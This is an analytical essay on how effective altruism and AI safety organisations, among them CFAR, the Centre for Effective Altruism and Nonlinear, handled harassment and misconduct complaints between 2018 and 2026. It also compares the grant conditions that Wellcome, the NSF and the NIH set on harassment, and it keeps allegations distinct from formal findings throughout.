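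Under the formula, different measures need different standards of evidence. Ana's director could give her another supervisor on fairly weak evidence, because an innocent mentor would lose little. Telling every funder in AI safety that her mentor is a harasser should require much stronger evidence. But inaction also does harm where mentors are scarce, and requiring near-certainty for every measure would protect him but put the next fellow at risk.

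### Moving to a new employer before a finding

Someone accused of misconduct can change jobs without a finding on record. If colleagues know of a problem but nobody reports it, the old employer has nothing to disclose. If someone does complain, the accused can resign before the inquiry ends. Li resigned in April 2021, before the University of Florida finished evaluating his case. His letter gave no reason, and the university made no public announcement. Reporters obtained his personnel file under Florida's public records law, which would not help anyone checking on a former employee of a private nonprofit.

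Marcy taught at San Francisco State University before he moved to Berkeley in 1999. After he resigned in 2015, former students alleged that he had also harassed women at San Francisco State. Golden Gate Xpress' *Allegations tie Berkeley sexual assault scandal to SF State* reports that one of them, who graduated in 1991, said she had been discouraged from filing a formal complaint. These remain allegations, and by then San Francisco State no longer kept records from that period. If nobody had filed a complaint, even a careful check by Berkeley in 1999 would have found nothing.

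The University of California's permanent records help its own administrators see whether someone has been disciplined before, but these records are not automatically shared with other employers. About two-thirds of the perpetrators in the university's 113 cases no longer worked there, though it is unclear from this figure how many went on to other universities. ACM's sanctions still apply when someone changes jobs, because the society controls its own conferences and journals.

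An employer can partly close this gap by completing an investigation after the accused leaves and keeping the result. A new employer can ask candidates to let previous employers disclose findings and unfinished inquiries. Asking about unfinished inquiries could lead the new employer to reject an innocent person, so it should let the candidate explain and, where possible, wait for the outcome.

Small AI safety organisations may find all of this difficult. If Ana's mentor left his post for an independent research grant, he might have no new employer to run such a check. His old employer might drop the inquiry to save money, and his next fellow would have no record to consult.

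## Cases around AI safety from 2018 to 2023

Universities and scientific societies have investigators, written procedures and money for lawyers. The small organisations around AI safety often had none of these when they received complaints between 2018 and 2023, so volunteers, friends of the accused and a writer on a web forum did much of the fact-finding. A formal process reached a finding in only one of the cases below. The other accusations remain allegations, although one organisation said publicly that it believed the accusers in its case.

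### A disputes panel at the Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches workshops on reasoning and grew out of the rationalist community. In 2017 it appointed three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to hear disputes among its alumni. Most of what follows comes from CFAR's own account.

In January 2018, a former partner of a man who attended and helped at CFAR events told the panel that he had abused them. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. CFAR wrote in March 2019 that the panel had left the allegations out of its report for privacy reasons, so the leaders did not know that anyone had alleged abuse. The leaders still thought they should have been suspicious, because the report repeated the man's descriptions of himself almost word for word.

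Three public posts in September 2018 set out allegations of abuse. The panel, which had already withheld the substance of the complaint from the people who had to decide, responded with an email that revealed the name of the accuser, who had confided in it. The email also wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new, and presented the panel's advice about access to events as something like a verdict on the man. CFAR apologised, disbanded the panel and banned the man provisionally, calling the ban a precaution and "not a statement of judgment". In November CFAR made the ban permanent and said it believed he had committed sexual abuse and widespread manipulation.

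CFAR reached that conclusion after listening to more people and re-examining its history with him. Its statements do not describe a hearing where he could respond. A pseudonymous writer, Defender (2026), still disputes the story and claims that people close to the events accept the man's version, though none will say so publicly.

CFAR's mistakes are better established than the man's conduct, because CFAR admitted them against its own interest. Some of its staff were his friends. Several staff members had found him manipulative and had kept him away from some events, but CFAR had no consistent policy. In 2017 he helped at a summer programme for high-school students and invited a minor to leave early and join him at a festival. Other staff intervened. The student did not go, and does not believe they were harmed. CFAR stopped inviting him to youth programmes but still invited him to some other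 events, and he attended two parties after workshops when the panel had already received the complaint.

CFAR then tightened its checks on staff, volunteers and guests, and made it easier for employees to veto an invitation. It also concluded that it had needed procedures that work even when someone has manipulated the people running them. For instance, the panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. Critics noted that CFAR took six months to disclose the accused man's volunteer work and his friendships with staff, though it must have known about both in September.

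### Seven women's accounts in TIME

On 3 February 2023, TIME published the accounts of seven women who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the accounts against documents and with people the women had told soon afterwards. It did not name the accused men because the women feared retaliation, and it printed a denial from one of the men.

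Several women blamed the movement's culture, including the popularity of polyamory. One woman described a consensual relationship, which was not in itself misconduct. The women's stronger complaint was that men with influence over jobs pressured younger women who had little power to refuse. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher, said that men at informal gatherings tried to shame her when she declined. In November 2022, she had posted on the movement's forum about its treatment of women, and she removed the post after hostile replies.

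The longest account concerned a shared house in San Francisco, home to AI researchers, startup founders and effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused the house's male co-leader, her former boyfriend, of sexual misconduct. She told the female co-leader, who had her own complaint against him and recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned on the female co-leader. The man denied both allegations and said the female co-leader was using them to control the house. San Francisco police confirmed that the women had filed reports but did not confirm what officers did about them.

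The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One wrote that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible". The figures fit a group of about 31 people, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is 0.27 and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 0.96. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance that at least one of 31 people is an offender before anyone has complained. The residents needed to know how likely it was that this man was an offender, given what two women had told them.

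They brought in a mediator, a product manager known locally for handling such disputes. Nobody in the house had the authority to make a finding. The two women said that the mediator dwelt on the damage to the man's career and advised against going to the police. The mediator told TIME that this misrepresented her words, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can be retraumatising. She recommended that both co-leaders step down, but only the man did.

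The Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Health team objected that the article misrepresented how it responds to misconduct. It went through the accounts one by one:

| Account in TIME | What the team said it had known | What the team said it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishnan's experiences | Her forum post | Offered support and asked whether she wanted to share more |
| A prominent man in AI, accused by two women | Probably one of the two allegations; it was not certain who he was | Had banned the man it suspected from the Centre's events almost five years earlier |
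| A visit to Britain for a job interview | Promised more information later | Promised more information later |
| The San Francisco house | The accusation, for about a year | Barred the man from future events and offered the accuser help |
| Older men who asked students to join their relationships | Nothing | Nothing |

The team could therefore fairly say that it had acted on some of these complaints long before TIME contacted it. But its bans covered only the Centre's events, and the man from the house had last attended one about five years earlier, so his ban probably had little effect on him.

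Critics also pointed to a line that Julia Wise, a community liaison on the team, had written in 2022 about giving people "a second or third chance". She replied that she had meant people who make inappropriate comments, not people who commit assault.

Even a faultless team would have missed some harm. In a reply to the article, a woman who had spent seven years in the movement wrote that the senior researchers she approached for mentorship kept trying to date her, then avoided her after she turned them down. Most had been respectful, and she could not say that any one of them had broken a rule. She never reported it, because she had no particular person to report and feared for her career.

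### Owen Cotton-Barratt and the Community Health team

The allegation about a job interview in TIME's article led to the only formal finding. A woman said that an influential man in effective altruism had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, that she was surprised to be staying in his home, and that he made a sexual remark to her. On 20 February 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt acknowledged being the man. He had been a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, including AI.

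The woman had told Wise in 2021, several years after the visit. Wise gave her own account in a comment on *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation*, by Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues. Wise warned the woman that she was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and they went ahead because neither woman could think of a better option. Wise then spoke to him and to some of his colleagues. He apologised to the woman, who wrote to Wise that she felt relieved.

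Since 2020, however, Cotton-Barratt had sat on the board of the charity, now called Effective Ventures UK, that housed the Centre, so Wise was handling a complaint against someone with authority over her employer. She told her manager only part of the story and did not raise the matter with the board, although one of the colleagues she informed was also a board member. She learned of other incidents, partly from Cotton-Barratt himself, and did not contact a woman he said he had recently made uncomfortable. Asked whether she would have told the board without TIME's article, she said she hoped so but might not have.

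After the article appeared, Wise told the boards of Effective Ventures UK and its American sister charity. Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February, and the boards commissioned the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate.

In *A statement and an apology*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) wrote that he had not noticed he held significant power over the woman who spoke to TIME, and that on four other occasions he had expressed attraction in ways he regretted. He added details that TIME had not reported, saying that he had considered her a friend at the time and had suggested her for the job but had no part in the hiring decision. He did not accuse her of giving TIME inaccurate information. He paused new mentoring, funding recommendations and event organising, and said that he and his therapist would decide when he should resume. Commenters objected that poor judgement had caused the problem, so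 somebody else should decide.

In January 2024 the boards of the two charities, jointly known as EV, reported that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, several of whom were upset by it. They also found that in at least one case he had continued unwanted attempts at contact after being asked to stop. He said this finding confused him. The boards called his conduct sexual misconduct and found that it had caused substantial harm, some of which he should have foreseen. They barred him from their activities until February 2025 and required training before he returned. He accepted the restrictions and described the overall impression as broadly accurate.

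His admission did not include one important finding, that some of the incidents happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. Berkeley's astronomy department had also relied on a private warning from a friend, and nobody else in either case was well placed to check whether the warning had worked.

The boards found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's response, but she had no formal way to hand the case over, no policy told her when to inform the boards, and few people checked her decisions. The team had handled some reports about him reasonably and others badly. The boards considered disciplining team members but decided against it.

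They ordered written policies on conflicts of interest and on when to alert senior people. Wise reported that caseworkers now review their cases together each month, give one another second opinions and hand over cases where they have a conflict. The team was also developing a way to get independent advice on complaints about its own leaders. Meanwhile, Effective Ventures was spinning off its projects, which would be free to set their own rules. *CEA's response to sexual harassment* describes a later complaint inside the Centre that again strained its procedures.

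Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, and the boards withheld evidence to protect the women's anonymity and told readers to give their conclusions less weight for that reason. Still, an outside law firm had interviewed the accused man and several women, and it reported to boards that could act on its findings.

### Bloomberg's report on AI researchers

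Bloomberg's article of 7 March 2023 dealt more directly with AI safety. Eight women told its reporter that harassment and abuse were common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and five alleged sexual assault or other sexual misconduct. Gopalakrishnan and at least one other woman appear in both articles, so adding TIME's seven accounts to Bloomberg's eight would count them twice.

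Two of the allegations concerned AI researchers. One woman said that a researcher she was dating committed sexual misconduct against her. She reported him to the San Francisco police and said that people in the community questioned her mental health to discredit her. She later moved to Canada, where she still works in AI. Another woman said that a prominent AI researcher had abused her. She said that after she confronted him, employers withdrew job offers, organisers cancelled her talks, and people told her that such allegations set back AI safety.

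If her account is accurate, she suffered the kind of retaliation that a small field makes easy, and people used the importance of the work to justify it. No formal finding has confirmed this. Bloomberg reported no outcome from the police and named neither researcher. Critics within effective altruism complained that the article left unclear whether the men's employers or funders had known, information readers would need to judge any organisation's response.

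Some members also replied that the community had already shut out at least two of the men Bloomberg described. One was the man CFAR had banned, but his case only partly supports the reply, because the ban followed public accusations and reversed an earlier decision in his favour. Bloomberg quoted the panel's summary, which said he "should be seen as an ally". The reply does not address the two allegations against AI researchers, because nobody reported that any organisation had restricted either man.

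### An unofficial investigation of Nonlinear

Nonlinear, founded in 2021, is a small organisation that supports projects meant to reduce catastrophic risks. It has run a podcast of posts from the AI Alignment Forum and a single application form for more than 30 AI safety funders. Complaints about how it treated staff were circulating by late 2022. In March 2023 a member of the community wrote that several people were looking into the complaints, but that no governing body could force Nonlinear to do anything.

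On 6 September 2023, Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, the results of his own inquiry into the organisation. The post relied mostly on two former employees, who alleged mistreatment by Nonlinear's founders. In the version on the effective altruism movement's forum, Pace warned that he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture. One of the two former employees then posted her own account under a pseudonym and cautioned that written evidence could not support all of it. Within days, Nonlinear disputed 85 claims in Pace's post, and Pace announced that he had finished investigating.

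In its full rebuttal, published in December, Nonlinear stressed that the complaints came from two of its 21 employees and attributed them to disagreements over money and to feelings of isolation and persecution. It also alleged that one of the two complainants had accused many earlier employers and acquaintances of abuse.

Readers could establish that two people had complained, that Pace had looked for the worst, and that Nonlinear denied a great deal, but not how typical the two experiences were. If 5% of staff at a decent workplace and 25% at a bad one would make a serious complaint to an investigator who went looking, the chance of at least two complaints among 21 employees is 28% at the decent workplace and 98% at the bad one. A reader who had put the chance that Nonlinear was a bad workplace at 20% should then raise it to about 46%. The starting percentages are invented, and the calculation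 assumes that the two complained independently, but it shows why Pace's warning mattered. At 46%, a job applicant would be sensible to speak to other former staff, but a funder should want stronger evidence before cutting the organisation off.

The order of publication also mattered. A Nonlinear co-founder complained that the organisation's replies were buried in the comments and that readers took the first post as final. The LessWrong scores listed by Zerner (2023) in *Nonlinear (org)* are consistent with that complaint, with 323 for Pace's post and 104 for the rebuttal, though votes may also reflect which side readers found more convincing. *Effective Aspersions*, a critique of the investigation, scored 188.

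*Practically-A-Book Review* and other posts covered the evidence in detail, but their writers could not compel a witness or impose a remedy, and the dispute produced no formal finding. Pace gave the former employees a hearing when no institution had offered one. Ana could take her story to a writer like him if her director did nothing. She would reach a large audience, but readers would vote on her story, and the mentor might publish what he knew about her.

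### AI safety workplaces and the wider scene

The cases differ in how closely they touch AI safety and in who could have acted.

| Case | Where it happened | Link to AI safety | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | Workshops, a youth programme and private relationships | He helped at a 2015 summer programme for prospective AI safety researchers | CFAR, over its events |
| TIME | Mostly homes, dinners and informal gatherings | Some of the women and housemates worked in AI | The Centre, over its own events only |
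| Cotton-Barratt | His home and professional relationships | He could influence funding and careers in a neighbouring field | His fellow board members, had they known |
| Bloomberg | Relationships and the AI industry | The accused included AI researchers | Employers, event organisers and the police |
| Nonlinear | A workplace | Its projects served AI safety | Mainly its own founders |

Defenders of the movement argued that many incidents lay outside any organisation's control. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), published by Future Perfect, a Vox section that often covers effective altruism, similarly described a loose-knit community that no single institution governs. Wise asked in TIME how anyone could separate a community's problem from a Bay Area problem. This argument fits the San Francisco house and the private dinners. It does not fit CFAR, which gave the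 man a role at its events; Cotton-Barratt, a board member whose conduct the Centre's staff knew about; or Nonlinear, whose founders controlled the workplace in dispute.

The record for AI safety workplaces is thin. It consists of two untested allegations against AI researchers, an unresolved dispute over one small employer, and a finding against a man whose influence extended into the field. None involved a complaint about conduct inside one of the larger AI safety research organisations, though there may be complaints there that are not public.

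### Whether harassment is more common than elsewhere

Another common reply was that no study shows harassment to be more common in effective altruism or AI safety than elsewhere. That is true, but no study rules out a higher rate either.

Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She added that the movement has no membership list, which makes any rate hard to calculate. Suppose that the movement had 6,000 active members, about the number who attended its main conferences in 2022, and that each complaint came from a different person who had experienced harassment. In the studies collected by the National Academies, between 2.2% and 25% of people who experienced harassment formally reported it. Twenty complaints would then imply that between 80 and about 900 people were harassed each year, or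 1.3% to 15% of members. If all of them were women, who made up less than 30% of the movement in a 2020 survey, the range among women would be at least 4% to 50%. These ranges are too wide to show how common harassment was in the movement.

The women who spoke to TIME and some members of effective altruism gave reasons to expect higher rates of misconduct in the movement. It is young and mostly male, its members often live with colleagues, and some receive grants directly from people they know socially. Other members replied that journalists had collected old cases, many of them from the rationalist scene, and one woman wrote that she had found effective altruism better than other communities. The known risk factors make higher rates plausible, but they don't show what the rates are. The number of women who spoke to reporters doesn't show this either, because journalists sought out people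 with complaints.

After the articles appeared, the Centre planned to collect data on its community's experiences. One member wanted an independent firm to do it, as in the US Antarctic Program, because an organisation has an interest in a reassuring result. Another answered that outsiders would not know which settings to ask about. An outside firm could consult members on the questions while keeping control of the answers. It would have to use the same questions as surveys elsewhere for the results to be comparable.

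*Effective altruism, and the adjacent communities, has a sexism problem*, a member's post from February 2026, says it feels "completely irrelevant" whether the movement does better or worse than others. That is reasonable for an organisation deciding whether to repair its complaints procedure, which it should do however common harassment is. But a recruit choosing between fields would want to know how the movement compares, as would anyone who claims that its culture causes the harm.

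## The Centre for Effective Altruism case, 2024 to 2026

By late 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism had most of the safeguards that small organisations lacked in the earlier cases. It had revised its anti-harassment policy after TIME exposed its handling of an earlier complaint, and it had HR staff, a Community Health team and a board that could hear appeals. Frances Lorenz, who helped organise the Centre's EA Global conferences, turned to all of them over the next year or so. She described the result in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published on 27 February 2026.

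Lorenz, who now works on events for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, does not name the colleague she complained about. An outside lawyer and then an outside investigator found that he had harassed her. Neither report is public, so outsiders know their contents mainly from her. But the Centre's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, confirmed the outline of her account and apologised in a public reply on 3 March. The Centre had posted no correction under her post by September 2026.

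### A document that no recipient reported

In November 2024 a colleague on another team wrote a long document about several people at the Centre and in the wider community. According to Lorenz, it described a rape she had suffered that summer, which was unrelated to her work, and speculated about her mental health and private life. The colleague also wrote about having asked her out twice.

He sent it to the personnel department, Robinson, his own manager and two other colleagues. Personnel staff later gave it to the new chief operating officer, and it also reached the Centre's lawyers. At least 11 employees had seen it or had access to it by the end of Lorenz's appeal. She puts the staff at about 50. That fits the Centre's progress report, *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), which gives 42 core staff at the end of 2024 and 66 a year later.

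The Centre's policy required managers who saw suspected harassment to take appropriate steps or risk disciplinary action. That should have stopped the document from going further, but Lorenz says that none of the recipients reported it.

If each of the first five recipients had independently had a 30% chance of reporting the document, there was about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five would stay silent. Their silence therefore suggests that each was unlikely to report it, or that they did not decide independently. The second explanation is plausible because the people who should have received a report already had the document. An uneasy recipient could have assumed that the personnel department and the chief executive were dealing with it.

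Robinson gave a different reason. The colleague had complained to the personnel department about someone's behaviour, and staff concentrated on that complaint and overlooked what else he had written. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose own misconduct had led to the earlier reforms, suggested in a comment that readers may have felt uncomfortable but distrusted the feeling, or guessed that raising the matter would make things worse, though he called this speculation. The investigator who heard Lorenz's appeal found that managers had failed to recognise the sexual harassment, and found no evidence that they had recognised it and ignored it.

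### Nine months without an investigation

Lorenz found out about the document because one recipient told her privately and read parts of it aloud, while asking her not to let the personnel department know. The Centre had no procedure for informing her, so she could not have made a formal complaint about it unless a colleague told her it existed.

Lorenz then wrote to the Community Health team. Her partner, who helped her throughout, says that the team moved her team and the colleague's team out of the room they shared. The Centre then told the Community Health team to stay out of a personnel matter, and the personnel department said it would handle the matter. Lorenz heard nothing more. She began eating lunch in her team's room, or skipping it, to avoid meeting the colleague.

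The Centre left the complaint to its personnel staff, who had received the document in November and done nothing about its contents. Personnel staff are normally a sensible choice for a workplace complaint, since they know employment law and can act against an employee, but here their own inaction was part of the problem. The Community Health team could exclude a stranger from a conference, but it worked for the Centre and could not overrule the Centre's management.

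Robinson acknowledged that the Centre should have investigated "without requiring Frances to act first". He said the investigation began in August 2025, when she approached the legal team. By her account, she had already gone to Community Health months earlier.

The Centre was also building its own operations department at the time. The Centre says this department, which includes the lawyers and personnel staff, grew from five people to 16 during 2025. Inexperience or turnover may have contributed to the delay, although nobody at the Centre has offered that explanation.

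### The two legal tests

Lorenz's complaint depended on two UK laws that cover different people's conduct. The Equality Act 2010 covers the colleague's conduct. In outline, it defines harassment as unwanted conduct, related to a characteristic such as sex or disability, that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile, degrading or offensive environment for them. Sexual harassment is unwanted sexual conduct with the same purpose or effect.

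The words "purpose or effect" mean that a person can harass someone without intending to. Under the Act, a decision-maker relying on effect must consider how the complainant perceived the conduct, the other circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. A complaint about a harmless remark would fail the last part of the test, even if the remark made the complainant very upset.

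The Worker Protection Act 2023 required employers to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff. It took effect in October 2024, the month before the colleague wrote his document. The duty concerns the employer's actions, so an employer can breach it even if its managers meant well and did not know that anyone was harassing a colleague.

The employer's duty to prevent harassment under the 2023 Act covers only sexual harassment. An investigator who applies only the general harassment test may therefore never consider whether the employer also failed in that duty.

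### An investigation by the employer's own lawyers

Lorenz made a formal complaint in August 2025. The director of her team pushed for an outside review, and the Centre hired an external lawyer to decide the case. However, the Centre's own lawyers conducted the interviews, so the external lawyer relied on evidence the employer had gathered.

The in-house lawyers made other decisions that limited the inquiry. They applied the general harassment test because, they later said, Lorenz had not asked for the sexual harassment test. They held no formal grievance hearing, because they did not want her to feel that she had to run the process. They did not investigate the managers who had received the document, which they said would have delayed the result. The lawyers said that they skipped the hearing and left out the managers for her benefit, but she says that nobody asked her about the managers.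 Leaving them out also spared Robinson, the most senior person in the organisation, from scrutiny by people who worked under him.

Lorenz asked to see the document, with parts blacked out if necessary, before the lawyer reached a decision. She was not given it, which the appeal investigator later criticised. She was complaining about a text she knew only from what a colleague had read to her, while its author and the lawyers had read all of it. She has still seen only a summary. In 2026 she also used data protection law to request everything the Centre held about her.

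While taking her statement, the lawyers told her that the colleague had only been exploring whether to stay at the Centre. Under the Equality Act, that explanation is relevant to his purpose but has little bearing on the effect on her. Lorenz thought the Centre focused far too much on his intentions and accepted his description of them. She argued that an organisation that assumes everyone means well will almost never find abuse. Intention can still matter when an employer chooses a penalty, since a careless employee and a malicious one may need different treatment.

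A confidential adviser like Radboud University's could have explained these choices to Lorenz and accompanied her to meetings. Her partner did this instead, with the Centre's permission. UK employees have a right to bring a colleague or a union representative to a grievance hearing, but employers can refuse anyone else.

### A no-contact order in an office of about 50

In October 2025 the Centre's lawyers told Lorenz that the external lawyer had found harassment. She wanted the Centre to bar the colleague temporarily from staff retreats and EA Global conferences. The conferences were her main responsibility, while his attendance was optional.

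The Centre refused, but it issued a no-contact order and said it was taking other steps that it could not disclose. It also planned manager training and policy changes, and offered Lorenz a medical consultation and an occupational health assessment. Lorenz and the other person covered by the order would keep working from the same Oxford office and receive invitations to the same events. According to Lorenz, staff suggested "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times" to keep them apart.

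A no-contact order can work where the employer can separate people by building, shift or department. In a small office with one cafeteria, the complainant is left to plan her day around the man she complained about, even if the order formally applies to both. The Centre could have asked him to work remotely for a time, or kept him away from a few events. He would have kept his job either way, and an outside lawyer had already upheld the complaint.

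The Centre had acted on much less evidence against outsiders. It had barred the accused man in the San Francisco house case from its events because of an untested allegation. In Lorenz's case it had a finding and still let the colleague attend. Employers owe staff duties that conference organisers don't owe attendees, which may explain some of the caution, but those duties do not obviously include a place at an optional conference.

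Lorenz resigned. A former colleague on the events staff has since written that she also left because of how the Centre handled the case. Her account appears in Lorenz (2026), in *Discrimination in AI safety*. She says she criticised the Centre's handling in her exit interview, and that nobody passed the criticism on to its leaders.

### The appeal

After resigning, Lorenz appealed to the board because she wanted the organisation to accept responsibility and an outsider to give her written findings directly. The board appointed an investigator who, according to Lorenz's partner, interviewed everyone involved.

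| | First investigation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The Centre | The board |
| Who did the interviews | The Centre's lawyers | The outside investigator |
| Legal test | Harassment | Sexual harassment |
| Managers' conduct | Not investigated | Examined |
| Finding | Harassment | Sexual harassment, and a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent it |
| What Lorenz received | The result, in a call with the Centre's lawyers | The investigator's report |
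| What followed | A no-contact order, a plan for training and new policies | An apology, the colleague's departure and a settlement |

The Centre told the investigator that its employees were unusually open with their managers and valued candid conversation, but he did not accept this as a mitigating factor. He found it hard to understand why each manager had failed to see that the information was "highly personal and sensitive", even if they had not recognised it as sexual harassment. Lorenz added that her own team had been equally open and nobody in it had harassed anyone.

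He also concluded that "reasonable steps were not taken" when the colleague wrote and circulated the document. Lorenz calls this a breach of the Worker Protection Act. The parties settled before any tribunal heard a claim, so no court has ruled on it. The investigator's finding covers the writing and circulation of the document, but much of the harm Lorenz describes came from the months of inaction that followed.

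Robinson contacted Lorenz on the day the investigator shared his report. By then or soon afterwards, the Centre had started a process that ended in the colleague's resignation. It hired an experienced personnel manager and introduced a policy on professional and personal interactions. Robinson sent a written apology that used the words "sexual harassment", which earlier apologies had avoided. Lorenz found it sincere and welcomed the new manager. She thought the policy was confused and doubted that policy had been the problem, since the colleague had sent the harassing document to the people who were supposed to receive reports of harassment.

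### Why the Centre changed course

The Centre treated Lorenz very differently after the appeal, and she says she cannot know why. Its leaders may have learned from the appeal how serious the matter was. But some weeks before the investigator reported, she had also told a board member that she intended to write about it publicly. Another change, which she mentioned in her reply to Robinson, was that a respected, more senior man in the community had contacted him directly to express concern.

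The investigator's report gave the Centre good reasons to act. The investigator applied the more specific test and found fault with the organisation as well as one employee. But Robinson and other leaders had read the document about a year earlier, so they learned little about its contents from the report. The adverse report also made an employment tribunal claim more dangerous for the Centre, even if Lorenz never published anything.

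These explanations predict nearly the same behaviour. Leaders persuaded by the findings would have apologised, removed the colleague and settled, but so would leaders who feared a lawsuit or bad publicity. It would help to know when the Centre began the process that led to the colleague's resignation, because the report alone could not explain a process that began before it arrived. Neither Lorenz nor Robinson has given that date. The Centre's internal discussions would be better evidence, but when Lorenz asked about its decisions, Robinson often answered that the law prevented him from giving more detail.

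It is uncertain whether the findings or the publicity changed the outcome, and this matters to the next person with a complaint. If the findings did, she has reason to use the appeal procedure and can keep her name private. If the publicity did, she may get a remedy only by threatening to make painful events in her life public.

### The settlement and the chief executive's reply

Lorenz agreed not to bring legal claims in return for compensation. The settlement had no confidentiality clause, which surprised her lawyer, and she says the Centre never tried to discourage her from writing publicly. The Centre also paid for a lawyer to advise her on the agreement, but she points out that this is standard in Britain, where she could not have validly signed away her claims without independent advice.

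Leaving out the clause was also in the Centre's interest, as Lorenz herself argued. She would not sign an agreement that silenced her, and without a settlement she could both publish and sue. Whatever the Centre's motive, the public learned far more than it usually does.

Robinson then admitted failures under his own name, including his own inaction, on a forum that the Centre runs. Several of his employees posted messages of support for Lorenz there. Robinson did not contest either finding, Lorenz's account of the nine months or the terms of the settlement, but he described the document differently. He said it was a personnel complaint about a colleague, which the Centre had to keep confidential, take seriously and not punish, and that the staff's mistake was to follow a standard process too narrowly.

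Lorenz rejected this the same day. She replied that the author had sent the document to five people and that at least 11 eventually had it, so it was no longer a confidential complaint. A commenter defended part of the Centre's conduct on the grounds that the personnel department had passed the document only to the chief operating officer and the lawyers, who would need it to judge whether harassment had occurred. That is a fair defence of the later sharing, but it makes the failure to judge the document harder to explain.

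Another commenter argued that a personnel department should not alert the subject of a complaint or retaliate against the person who made it. Robinson never said that the complaint was about Lorenz, and nobody at the Centre had told Lorenz of any concern about her. The right to complain about a colleague also does not include a right to harass one in the process. Lorenz wrote that, on the first day, the department could have stopped the document circulating, asked the author to resubmit his complaint without other people's private information, and opened a separate inquiry into what he had written about her. His complaint would still have been protected, and her case would have begun nine months sooner.

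Robinson's reply did not answer her questions about why the outcome changed after the appeal, or whether any manager faced the disciplinary action that the Centre's policy had threatened. He said that the report recommended training, which had begun, but that it would be naive to expect training to solve every problem. He promised more staff and a culture in which employees take responsibility for preventing harassment. Some commenters called for leaders to resign. Lorenz said it was reasonable to want new leaders and also reasonable not to.

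The post may also have made other people less willing to report. One anonymous commenter claimed to know of similar and worse incidents in effective altruism, AI safety and the rationalist community. They said they had planned to report them to the Centre but no longer would after reading Lorenz's post. One comment is not enough to tell how many others felt the same. In October 2026 Lorenz and two others began collecting incident reports themselves.

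## Funders that attach conditions to grants

Lorenz waited nine months for her employer to investigate, and nobody outside the Centre for Effective Altruism had an obvious way to make it start sooner. A funder that had made prompt investigation a condition of its grants would have had one. Several large science funders require the organisations they fund to keep a policy against harassment, investigate complaints and report certain cases. The funder can then replace the researcher who leads a project, refuse that person's future applications or, as a last resort, stop paying the organisation. It leaves the employer to establish what happened and decides only what to do with its own money.

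### Wellcome, the NSF and the NIH

Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, announced rules on harassment in May 2018. Researchers whose employer had found them guilty of harassment could lose funding, Kwon reported in *Wellcome Trust Makes Reporting Harassment Mandatory*, and universities that failed to investigate or report could be temporarily banned from applying. Wellcome's *Bullying, harassment, abuse and harm policy*, last updated in April 2023, requires organisations to tell the charity when they open a formal investigation into anyone associated with a grant, and again when the investigation and any appeal end. The whole process should take no more than a year.

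Before Wellcome pays a grant, it also requires the applicant's organisation to confirm that the lead applicant has no current disciplinary warning or active sanction for bullying or harassment. If the applicant arrived less than 12 months ago, the organisation should ask their previous employer. Penalties range from a letter of reprimand to a permanent ban on applying. When Wellcome withdraws a grant from its holder, it may transfer the money to another researcher so that junior staff keep their jobs.

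The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published its grant condition on reporting harassment in the Federal Register in September 2018. A funded organisation has ten business days to report a harassment finding against a researcher who leads or co-leads an NSF project. It must also report if it suspends such a researcher or restricts their work because of an investigation. These rules apply even if the conduct had nothing to do with the grant, and the report must not identify the complainant. The NSF may then ask for a substitute, remove the researcher, or reduce or end the award. In its replies to comments on the draft, the NSF said it expected to suspend or end an award only if it could find no reasonable alternative.

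The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest of the three funders, at first relied on complaints. Before 2018 it had never removed a lead researcher from a grant for sexual harassment, according to The Scientist's *Sexual Harassment Complaints in Academia Are Up Since 2018*. By June 2021 it had received more than 300 complaints, and 75 researchers had been removed from grants. Congress then made reporting compulsory. Since July 2022, institutions have had to tell the NIH within 30 days when they remove or discipline a lead researcher or other key person over harassment, bullying, retaliation or hostile working conditions.

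| | Wellcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an organisation reports | The start and outcome of a formal investigation | A finding, or a suspension or other restriction | Removal or discipline |
| Whom the rule covers | Anyone associated with a grant, including students | Lead and co-lead researchers | Lead researchers and other named key staff |
| Bullying unrelated to sex, race or another protected trait | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
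| Deadline for reporting | None stated | 10 business days | 30 days |
| Position in 2026 | In force | In force; new guidance in preparation | In force; strengthened in February |

The NSF's rule is the least secure of the three. NSF (2026) kept the term almost unchanged in its grant conditions of 31 July, but the agency is rewriting the surrounding guidance. According to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*, the draft drops references to the officials who coordinate sex discrimination complaints at universities, although the underlying laws still apply. In slides about the draft, NSF (2026) set a target of early to mid fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, for the new guidance.

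### What institutions report

The NSF received 13 notifications of alleged harassment in its rule's first fiscal year, which ended in September 2019, and three more in the next three weeks, according to AdjunctNation's *NSF Receives Reports of 16 Cases of Alleged Harassment by Grantees* (2019). About 3,000 organisations receive NSF money. The rule applied only to awards made or amended after it took effect, which partly explains the low number.

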